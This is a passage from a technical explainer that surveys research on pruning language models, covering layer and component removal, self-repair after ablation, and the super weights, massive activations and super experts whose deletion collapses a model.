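Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of each model without retraining and reported that each kept 85 to 92% of its average score across 13 benchmarks. But on one of these, XSum, which requires the model to write a summary, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

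In *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026), Lim, Yoo and colleagues applied ShortGPT's method to three models from 2025 that reason at length before answering. They tested the models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming, allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer. The table compares the studies' average scores without healing. The row for Basu and colleagues uses their combined score.

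| Study | Model | Layers removed | Type of test | Intact | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 10 of 40 | mostly multiple choice | 55.1 | 50.5 |
| Basu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | 8 of 32 | multiple choice | 72.3 | 60.0 |
| Lim and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 7 of 40 | long written answers | 76.7 | 6.2 |
| Lim and colleagues | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 7 of 40 | long written answers | 71.0 | 2.2 |
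| Lim and colleagues | Magistral-Small-2506 | 7 of 40 | long written answers | 70.3 | 0.0 |

The newer study used different models and different tests from the older studies, so the table can't show which change caused the collapse. The tests clearly account for some of it. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing even one layer can sharply reduce scores in mathematics and programming, and that the depth of such layers differs between models.

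The choice of model may also explain some of the difference. Measuring perplexity doesn't require long answers, yet Qwen3.5-2B still did worse on it than the older models. Removing four layers multiplied its perplexity by about 2.5, even with the better choice of layers, compared with 1.6 for LLaMA-2-7B and 1.3 for Mistral-7B. But Qwen3.5-2B is much smaller and has only 24 layers, so four layers are a larger share of it. The 2024 figure of "up to half" applies to Llama-2 models, with healing, on multiple-choice questions. There is no good evidence that a current model would withstand losing close to half its layers.

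### Why several deletions cost more than their sum

Deleting any one of 21 layers in LLaMA-2-7B raises perplexity by less than 0.5, but deleting even the best set of eight raises it by 6.1, more than the 4 that eight increases of 0.5 would add up to. Part of the difference arises because perplexity is an exponential, so equal increases in loss multiply it. But if the increases in loss simply added up, eight deletions that each raised perplexity by the full 0.5 would together bring it to about 11.0, and the best set brought it to 11.6. The true excess is probably larger, because each of the 21 layers raises perplexity by less than 0.5.

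One reason may be the geometry of the stream. The turning layer in the example above had a block influence of 0.04. If the next layer turns the stream another 16.3 degrees in the same direction, it also scores 0.04, and the two scores add up to 0.08. But the combined turn is 32.5 degrees, and one minus its cosine is 0.16, twice the sum. Adding up the separate scores therefore understates how far small turns in the same direction move the stream. Two such turns in opposite directions would cancel out, so removing both layers would leave the next one with its usual input. The method of Gromov and colleagues has the advantage of capturing both effects, because it compares the streams at the two ends of a block instead of adding up scores for single layers.

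After one layer is removed, its neighbours may still do similar work. Removing a neighbour as well may eliminate that work, and every later layer then receives an input further from those it received in training.

*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) measures how much of the damage comes from such combinations. If c is the increase in loss after a deletion, the interaction between groups of layers i and j is

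interaction(i, j) = c(i and j together) − c(i) − c(j)

The interaction between deletions is the gap between the damage from removing several groups together and the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. If removing either of two groups raises the loss by 0.1 and removing both raises it by 0.3, the interaction is 0.1. In Qwen3-1.7B, the interaction averaged 21% of the total damage with two groups removed and 50% with six. In a Llama model, it rose from 7% to 25% over the same range. In Qwen3-14B, it was 22% with four groups removed.

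The interactions were strongest between nearby groups and faded to near zero beyond about 10 layers apart. This favours spreading deletions out, and may be one reason why block influence did badly on perplexity in LLaMA-2-7B, where it selected seven consecutive deep layers. When three groups were removed, interactions between pairs explained 52% to 76% of the excess, and the rest came from all three together. Interactions among three or more groups mattered more as the cuts grew. The critical layers are an exception. Removing one already ruins the model, so removing a second adds little and the interaction is negative.

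### Removing attention or MLPs instead of whole layers

A layer's attention block and its MLP each add their output to the residual stream, so an engineer can delete one and keep the other. *GatePrune* (2025) describes how to score them separately using block influence, which compares the stream before and after each one. In many middle and late layers, attention scores far lower than the MLP.

In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) removed the attention blocks, the MLPs, or both from the last third of the layers of Llama-2-13B. The average score over four benchmarks fell from 58.5 to 56.8 without the attention blocks, to 48.2 without the MLPs, and to 45.4 without either. The effect varied by benchmark. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, it lost 2 points without attention and 25 without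 the MLPs. On MMLU it lost more without attention (4.1 points) than without the MLPs (2.0), and the 7-billion-parameter model showed the same reversal.

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) extended the attention-removal test to newer models. They ranked the attention blocks by block influence and removed up to 16 of them. The table shows accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%.

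| Model | Layers | Intact | 8 removed | 12 removed | 16 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 76.3 | 74.2 | 71.5 | 61.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 81.5 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 80.5 | 73.5 | 63.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 83.5 | 77.8 | 63.2 | 57.6 |

With 12 attention blocks removed, the three older models lost 3 to 5 points and the two Qwen3 models lost 17 to 20, even though 12 blocks are a slightly smaller share of a Qwen3 model. Every model took the same test, so the difference must come from the models. It may be a trait of the Qwen family rather than of newer models in general, since the original Qwen models were also the first to fail in the experiments of Gromov and colleagues.

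Accuracy also doesn't reflect all of the damage. Removing more attention blocks from the Llama and Mistral models widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy, sometimes while accuracy barely changed. Tropeano and colleagues did not remove MLPs, because earlier studies had found the losses too severe. In one of those studies, removing eight MLPs lowered Mistral's average score from 70.3% to 53.4%, while removing eight attention blocks lowered it only to 69.7%.

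All these comparisons remove equal numbers of attention blocks and MLPs, but an MLP is usually much larger. Lim and colleagues instead removed equal numbers of parameters from Qwen3-14B, about 1.5 billion, which meant taking out either 24 of its 40 attention blocks or six of its MLPs. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the intact model averaged 67%. It scored 0.4% without the attention blocks and 8.8% without the MLPs. Removing an attention block usually does less damage than removing an MLP, but at least on these long-answer tests, attention was the more damaging loss when the number of parameters was equal.

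Removing parameters without deleting any whole block did much less harm. When Lim and colleagues removed about 1.5 billion parameters from Qwen3-14B by deleting the least active neurons from all 40 MLPs, the model still averaged 58.8%. Whether to cut attention or MLPs also depends on whether the goal is a faster model or a smaller one. In tests by Tyukin and colleagues, removing a third of the attention blocks from Llama-2-7B reduced the time per token by about 21%. Removing a third of the MLPs reduced it by only about 7%, though it made the model considerably smaller.

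## Do the remaining parts make up for a missing one?

When a component is missing, later components receive a changed input, so their outputs change too. Often this adds to the damage, but sometimes it restores part of what the missing component contributed, which researchers call self-repair. Self-repair happens within a single run of the model, unlike the recovery of a deleted capability through further training. It also goes beyond the passive redundancy of residual networks, where the remaining blocks only have to keep working as before.

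### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". They measured success with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before a final step turns them into probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

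Wang and colleagues found that three attention heads, which they named name movers, did most of the last step by attending to "Mary" and copying it to the output. When they ablated all three at once, the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5%. Eight other heads, the "backup name movers", now did the copying. Before the ablation, four of these had closely resembled the name movers, while the others had behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

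Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and found a somewhat larger loss, with the gap falling from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads' own contribution to the gap roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers fixed these heads' outputs at their values in the intact model, the gap shrank by a further 0.57, so the change in the backup heads accounts for much of the repair. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each group alone.

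### Direct effect and total effect

A component can raise the right token's logit itself, or it can supply information that later components use. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two with a pair of measures. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to a token's logit on its own:

direct effect = (c · w) / S

Here c is the vector that the component adds to the residual stream, w is the vector that the last matrix uses to score the token, and S is the divisor in the final normalisation, kept at its value in the intact model. The total effect is the whole change in the logit when the experimenter ablates the component and lets everything after it run as usual:

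total effect = logit after ablation − logit before ablation

If nothing downstream responded, the total effect would equal the change in the component's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = total effect − change in direct effect

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit. Ablating it removes that contribution, so the change in direct effect is −2.0. If the final logit falls by only 0.8, self-repair is −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2, so the rest of the network has restored 60% of the loss. If the logit had instead fallen by 3.0, self-repair would be −1.0, meaning that later components perform worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage" but did not study it.

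### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, built to the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each statement, they ablated every attention block and every MLP in turn by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other statements, and tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

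In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. But when they ablated the attention block in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 added much more to the top token's logit than before, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

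Late MLPs also responded to ablations, by lowering the top token's logit less than they did in the intact model. Both responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was also fairly regular there. At layer 23, the direct effect of the ablated attention block accounted for 92% of the variation in how strongly later layers responded, and almost all of that response came from MLPs.

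Damage from ablating the early layers instead grew in later layers, because those layers depend on what the early ones compute. The direct effects of ablation were close to zero, but the total effects were large. This pattern was most extreme for the first layer.

Factual statements are a narrow test and whole layers are large units, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from the Pile and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads, especially in later layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The same was true in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

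The repair was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. When a given head was ablated, the rest of the network might make up for very little of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect showed no clear relation to the loss from ablating it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clean mechanism was unlikely to explain the repair, and they described two that contribute to it.

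### Rescaling and erasure

One of these mechanisms is the final normalisation. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream, which shrinks the divisor and enlarges everything that remains. For a head with nothing after it except this normalisation, the change in the logit is

total effect = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

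where S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head contributes 2.0 of it, and S/S′ is 1.04. The first term is then +0.60 and the second is −2.08, so the logit falls by 1.48 instead of 2.0. Rescaling alone has restored 0.52, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda checked the divisor for one head of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Across models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme cases from dominating the average. They also describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which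 is a different quantity.

The other mechanism involves MLP neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 1.4 in response, for a net contribution of 0.6. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The formula counts the remaining 1.4 as self-repair, although the neuron has only stopped cancelling the head's output.

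A few neurons often provide much of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B. On over 40% of the tokens they examined, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Different neurons helped on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda don't report what share of the total compensation comes from this mechanism, partly because many other neurons also change slightly in both directions and largely cancel out.

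Some attention heads erase signals too. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that attends to a word when earlier layers are about to repeat it, and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it helps the model predict "war". In the sentences about Mary and John, this head and a similar one lower the right name's logit. They lower it less once the name movers are removed, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair among later heads. Most of the rest comes from the backup heads. The name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to the name, so they attend to it and copy it more when that output is missing.

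Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same kind of sentence to divide the repair in GPT-2 XL exactly by source. Ablating ten heads that retrieve the name triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from copy-suppressing heads that suppressed less after the ablation, a net 0.51 came from all the other heads and MLPs, and 0.14 (about 14%) came from normalisation.

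Estimates of normalisation's share therefore differ widely. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put it at no more than 4.5% of the response in the neurons they checked. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Rushing and Nanda measured single logits, while the two later studies measured the gap between the logits of two candidate answers. Rescaling multiplies both, so it adds more to a single logit of 15 than to a gap of 4.

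### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. The heads that retrieve the name contribute different amounts in different models, so the researchers adjusted each ablation to remove a contribution of about 0.8 logits. The table shows how much the gap between the right and wrong names shrank after the ablation. A negative number means it grew. For the last column, they repeated the ablation while holding the main repairing heads at their outputs from the intact model.

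| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss in the final gap | Share restored | Loss with repairing heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while the two largest recovered about a third of it. One reason is that the heads that suppress copying have a weaker effect in the larger models, so those models gain less when these heads suppress less. The heads normally subtract 1.1 logits from the right name's lead in the 410M model, about a quarter of it, but only 0.2 in the 12B model.

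The larger models still have heads that respond in ways that reduce the damage. In the 12B model, preventing the main backup heads from responding increased the loss by 0.30 logits. But this compensation was spread over 34 heads, compared with one in the 1B model, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in other heads may cancel much of it. In the three largest models, the loss with the repairing heads held fixed was greater than the contribution removed, so the rest of the network was making the damage worse.

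Rounding the heads' weights to 4 bits, a common way to compress a model, produced a similar pattern to ablating the heads. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model, with some variation in between.

These results cover only one task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards. Size also can't be the only factor, since McGrath and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model restored about 70% on factual statements. Still, the trend makes self-repair an unlikely explanation for the finding, by Lad and colleagues and Gromov and colleagues, that larger models tolerate layer deletion better.

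### A learned function or a by-product?

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without any dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it may still strengthen the effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on sentences like those about Mary and John increased the self-repair of one name mover, and suggests dropout as a possible reason.

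It is harder to explain why a network trained without dropout would learn to compensate for ablation, which never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would reward robustness, but they have no direct evidence for this.

Self-repair may instead be a side effect of mechanisms that are useful in an intact model. Rescaling follows from the arithmetic of normalisation, and copy suppression makes predictions better calibrated. In McDougall and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 Small was slightly overconfident with its main copy-suppressing head and slightly underconfident without that head's direct effect.

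Backup heads look more like parts built to replace missing ones, but Rushing and Nanda offer a simpler explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it also leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job. As evidence, they note that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, and start copying them in the test sentences when given the input that the name movers normally receive. However, they had the impression that some basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, have no such replacements.

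Ahmad and colleagues tested more directly whether components switch on in response to damage. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the answer. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved them in steps from their value on one statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later units, such as single neurons, supported the original answer. If a unit worked as an emergency reserve, its contribution should stay flat until the signal became weak and then rise. They found something close to a straight line:

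E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here E is the later unit's support for the answer, and λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 (intact) through 0 (no signal either way) to −1 (fully reversed). The constant "own" is the unit's support when λ is 0, and γ is fixed. Suppose a unit has own = 0.1 and γ = −0.4. In the intact model its support is −0.3, so it works against the answer. When the signal is removed, its support is +0.1. An ordinary ablation would show only these two points, so the unit would seem to have started compensating for the lost signal, even though it follows the same rule throughout.

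Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the response at strengths in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. λ stayed between values that the neurons take on ordinary statements, so unnatural activations probably don't explain these responses. However, the experiment covers only one-word answers, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights link them to words for truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, the responses of seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line.

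Gong and colleagues' results for the backup heads also fit a gradual response better than a switch. These heads already contributed 0.57 to the gap before any ablation, and their contribution grew step by step as more name movers were removed.

Training data may explain why models have several components for one job. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) argue that different parts of a text often carry separate evidence about the same hidden fact, such as its topic. A model can learn a separate route for each source of evidence, and some routes remain when one is lost. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences whose segments shared a hidden variable, and others on sequences with similar surface statistics but no shared variable. Heads clearly compensated for one another in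 the first group, but compensation was close to zero in the second. The effect for whole layers was much weaker and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

These results favour the by-product explanation. Explaining them doesn't require a component that detects damage, and most of the repair comes from components that have a use in the intact model. The results don't rule out that training also rewards redundancy for its own sake, particularly in models trained with dropout.

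### What self-repair does to ablation studies

Researchers often measure a component's importance by the damage from ablating it. Self-repair can make that measure far too low. GPT-2 Small's three name movers do most of the final step of a task, yet they look almost irrelevant to it when judged by total effect. The backups also look unimportant, because removing one does little while the name movers are present.

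Gong and colleagues' method finds such backups by measuring each head twice:

score = effect of ablating the head with the name movers removed − effect of ablating it with them present

This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablations and 50% for guessing. The improvement depends on knowing which main components to remove first. With other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across twelve test cases covering four kinds of mechanism, the score's correlation with measured repair averaged only 0.12, although it was positive in eleven.

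Finding the backup heads does not guarantee a complete account of a circuit. Wang and colleagues included them in their description of the name circuit, then removed further sets of heads from both the circuit and the whole model. For some sets, the circuit's output differed from the model's by as much as 3.09 logits, or 87% of the intact model's gap between the right and wrong names.

Rushing and Nanda think ablation remains useful for finding important components, because the repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. An important head can lose half its measured effect and still stand out. Exact effect sizes and the classification of borderline components are less reliable. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the stream's length most, or holding the normalisation fixed during the ablation. Comparing the total effect with the direct effect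 also helps, since a large direct effect combined with a small total effect suggests repair.

When pruning a network, adding up single-component scores can underestimate the damage. An engineer who finds that removing either the name movers or their backups alone does little damage might remove both, and the damage would be nearly twice the sum of the two separate effects. Trying to remove a behaviour carries the opposite risk, because deleting the components that normally produce it may leave it almost unchanged.

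## Why can deleting one weight or a few experts ruin a model?

Residual connections and self-repair keep the damage from most single deletions small, but some models collapse without one particular weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such a "super weight" in Llama-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. Setting only that weight to zero raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered its average score on seven short tests from 70.1% to 35.1%, close to guessing.

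A control experiment kept the super weight and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights. Perplexity rose only to 6.08, and the average score was 69.2%. This is a stricter control than deleting random weights, because large weights tend to matter more than small ones. Some of the 7,000 were larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't explain its importance.

### From one weight to an attention sink

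The super weight is in the third of Llama-7B's 32 layers, in the MLP's last matrix, which writes to the residual stream. Each entry of its output is a sum of products:

output_j = Σ_k W_jk · x_k

Here x_k is the activation of neuron k, and W_jk is the weight that connects it to entry j. If both are unusually large, their product dominates the sum. For example, an activation of 400 and a weight of 2.5 add 1,000 to an entry that might otherwise be around 1.

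Yu and colleagues use this to find super weights with a single prompt. They look for a layer where both the input and the output of this matrix contain a spike. The position of the input spike is k, and the position of the output spike is j. They then delete that weight and repeat the search until the spikes are mostly gone. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

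The huge entry in the residual stream is called a massive activation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values up to 100,000 times larger than others, which stay nearly the same whatever the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations through seven Llama and Qwen models and found that one or two early blocks write them. The residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by writing the opposite value. In Llama-2-7B, the massive activation lasts from the second layer to the second-to-last.

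Few tokens have a massive activation, because the MLP that writes it responds strongly to only one direction. In Llama-2-7B its output is roughly

massive activation ≈ λ · (s · h)²

where h is the token's normalised vector, s is the trigger direction and λ is a large constant. A token whose vector points a tenth as far along s gets only a hundredth of the output. The first token of a text nearly always triggers it. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention blocks apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text, which turns its vector towards s. In all seven models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation in first position, and few tokens did so elsewhere.

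Normalisation then gives the next block almost identical inputs for these tokens. If one entry of a 4,096-entry vector is 1,000 and the rest are around 1, the root mean square is 15.7. Dividing by it leaves the large entry at about 64 and shrinks the others, which distinguished this token from any other, to about 0.06.

An attention head scores each available token by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key, computed from the other one. A function called softmax turns the scores, or logits, into weights that add up to 1:

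weight_i = e^(logit_i) / Σ_j e^(logit_j)

Tokens with a massive activation have nearly constant keys, and the queries in many heads match those keys well, so these tokens become attention sinks. Sinks are useful because a head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant.

Suppose a head's attention logit is 6 for a sink and 0 for each of 20 ordinary tokens. Since e^6 is about 403, the sink gets 403/423, or 95% of the attention, and the other tokens share the remaining 5%. The sink carries little content, so the head adds little to the stream. If the sink's logit drops to 0, its share falls to 1/21, or about 5%, and the other tokens get 95%. The head then writes an average of these irrelevant tokens into the stream, with about 20 times their previous weight. Losing the massive activation could cause this in many heads at once.

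### What the lost sink does not explain

This account is incomplete for the models Yu and colleagues tested it on. They expected deleting the super weight to eliminate the attention sinks, but the sinks persisted even though the models no longer worked.

One possible reason is normalisation. In Llama-7B, deleting the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%. If the entry of 1,000 in the example above falls to 250, it is still about 62 after normalisation, so the token's key hardly changes. But the other entries rise from 0.06 to 0.25. Heads that attend mostly to the sink would then pick up about four times as much of the token's own content, which could harm the model even if the attention weights looked normal.

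In another test, Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight and put the massive activation back at the layer where it first appears. The average test score rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering about 42% of the drop. Perplexity improved much less, falling from 1,211 to 721, which reverses only about a tenth of the damage when measured as average prediction loss. The super weight must therefore matter in some other way too. One candidate is its effect on ordinary tokens, since it multiplies the same neuron's activation at every token.

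The damaged model favours punctuation and common function words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Sun, Chen and colleagues describe massive activations as bias terms, fixed amounts a network adds regardless of its input. A massive activation therefore looks vital under zero ablation but should matter much less under mean ablation.

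### Which models have such weights?

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion on five models at the positions Yu and colleagues had identified. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia articles and accuracy on ARC-Easy, where random guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
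|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

All five models collapsed as predictors of text, although OLMo-7B still answered most of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

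Subramanian and colleagues also deleted the two largest weights in the same type of matrix in five other models, with no measurable effect on perplexity or accuracy. They conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models, but the experiment mainly shows that size is a poor guide to which weights matter. They did not search these five models for activation spikes, the method that had found the critical weights before. One of the five, Llama-3.1-8B, has nearly the same design as Llama-3-8B, which collapsed.

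Changing the critical weights can also ruin a model. When Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only the 4,096 highest-ranked weights of OLMo-1B, its ARC-Easy score fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Fine-tuning 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised the score from 60.7% to 64.2%, but they ran this control only once.

Larger models are not necessarily safer from this kind of damage. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) studied the neurons that feed the massive activation. They ran each model on its beginning-of-text token and picked the five neurons with the largest activations in the layer where the massive activation arises. They then switched these neurons off by zeroing the "massive weights" that drive them. In Llama-3-8B, this removes about 41,000 weights, or 0.0005% of the total. In a reverse experiment, they kept these five neurons and switched off all the others in the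 same MLP.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Five neurons off | Only those five on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | perplexity | 8.2 | 123 | 21 |
| Llama-3-8B | accuracy | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | perplexity | 5.4 | 7,707 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | accuracy | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | perplexity | 3.6 | 1,135 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | accuracy | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

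The perplexities are averages over three text collections, and the accuracies over five tests. In all three models, switching off five neurons did far more harm than switching off the thousands of others in the same MLP. With the five neurons off, a chat version of Llama-3-8B just repeated the user's prompt.

Other models were less fragile. The performance of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, dropped considerably only after Oh and colleagues switched off about 50 neurons in one expert. Phi-3-medium was much more robust than the smaller Phi-3-mini. Both Phi-3 models used dropout, but only the larger one was robust, so Oh and colleagues suspect that its robustness came from dropout combined with longer training.

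Fine-tuning with dropout can also reduce the dependence. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B while randomly zeroing its massive weights, with a probability that started at 80% and fell to zero. They then switched off the top three neurons. With the fine-tuning method DoRA, the model scored 72.7%, compared with 40.3% without dropout. With another method, LoRA, dropout raised the score only from 40.4% to 47.7%.

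An engineer who knows where a super weight is can protect it during compression, but this may not be enough. In *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026) studied low-rank compression, which replaces a large matrix with the product of two thinner ones. The rank sets how thin they are. For the Llama-2-7B matrix that contains the super weight, they needed a rank of at least 1,500 to reproduce that weight, and a rank close to the maximum of 4,096 to reproduce all the weights that another compression method had marked as important.

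The matrix measures 4,096 by 11,008, so replacing it with the two thinner matrices saves space only if their rank is below about 2,985. Restoring the super weight by hand would therefore leave many other important weights wrong in a heavily compressed layer. Zagitov and colleagues found the same pattern in a layer without a super weight. They conclude that restoring the super weight is necessary but not sufficient to recover the layer's activations.

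The position of the critical weights depends partly on chance during training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds and found the three largest entries at the sink token in different positions in each. In the version they followed through training, the positions settled within about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Later fine-tuning doesn't seem to move the critical weights, since Yu and colleagues found the super weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B at the same positions in the chat versions.

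McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size of massive activations scales roughly with one over the square root of the weight decay coefficient, so four times as much decay roughly halves the peak. Longer training separates the few largest activation entries from the rest. When entries in Pythia-410M are ranked by size, the largest ratio between neighbours grew from about 1 to about 17 during training. In a much smaller and less trained model, removing the largest entry changed the sink token's root mean square by only about 5%, because several other entries were of similar size. A model may therefore come to depend on fewer entries as it trains, though McClendon and colleagues did not test this by deleting weights from fully trained models.

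### Super experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the MLP that writes a massive activation is one of many experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, record the largest value that each expert's last matrix produces. They call an expert a super expert if this value meets three conditions:

- It is in the top 0.5% of all experts in the model.
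- It is more than a tenth of the largest value in the model.
- It occurs in a layer where massive activations form.

The last condition excludes experts near the end of the network that produce large values but don't contribute to massive activations. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three largest values are 744, 540 and 430, and the fourth is 63.5, below the cut-off of 74.4. The model has three super experts among 6,144, one in each of three successive early layers. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, has ten among 15,677. Su and colleagues found the same experts with every kind of text they used.

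To remove an expert, they skipped it whenever the router chose it. As a control, they removed the same number of random experts, either from anywhere in the model or from the same layers. The last column below shows the same-layer control, which is stricter. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, and AIME is a hard math exam for American high-school students.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Without super experts | Without random experts |
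|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | perplexity | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.70 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | GSM8K | 89.6% | 42.4% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | AIME 2024 | 80.0% | 0% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | perplexity | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 97.6% | 4.0% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 79.3% | 0% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 66.3% | 0% | 67.0% |

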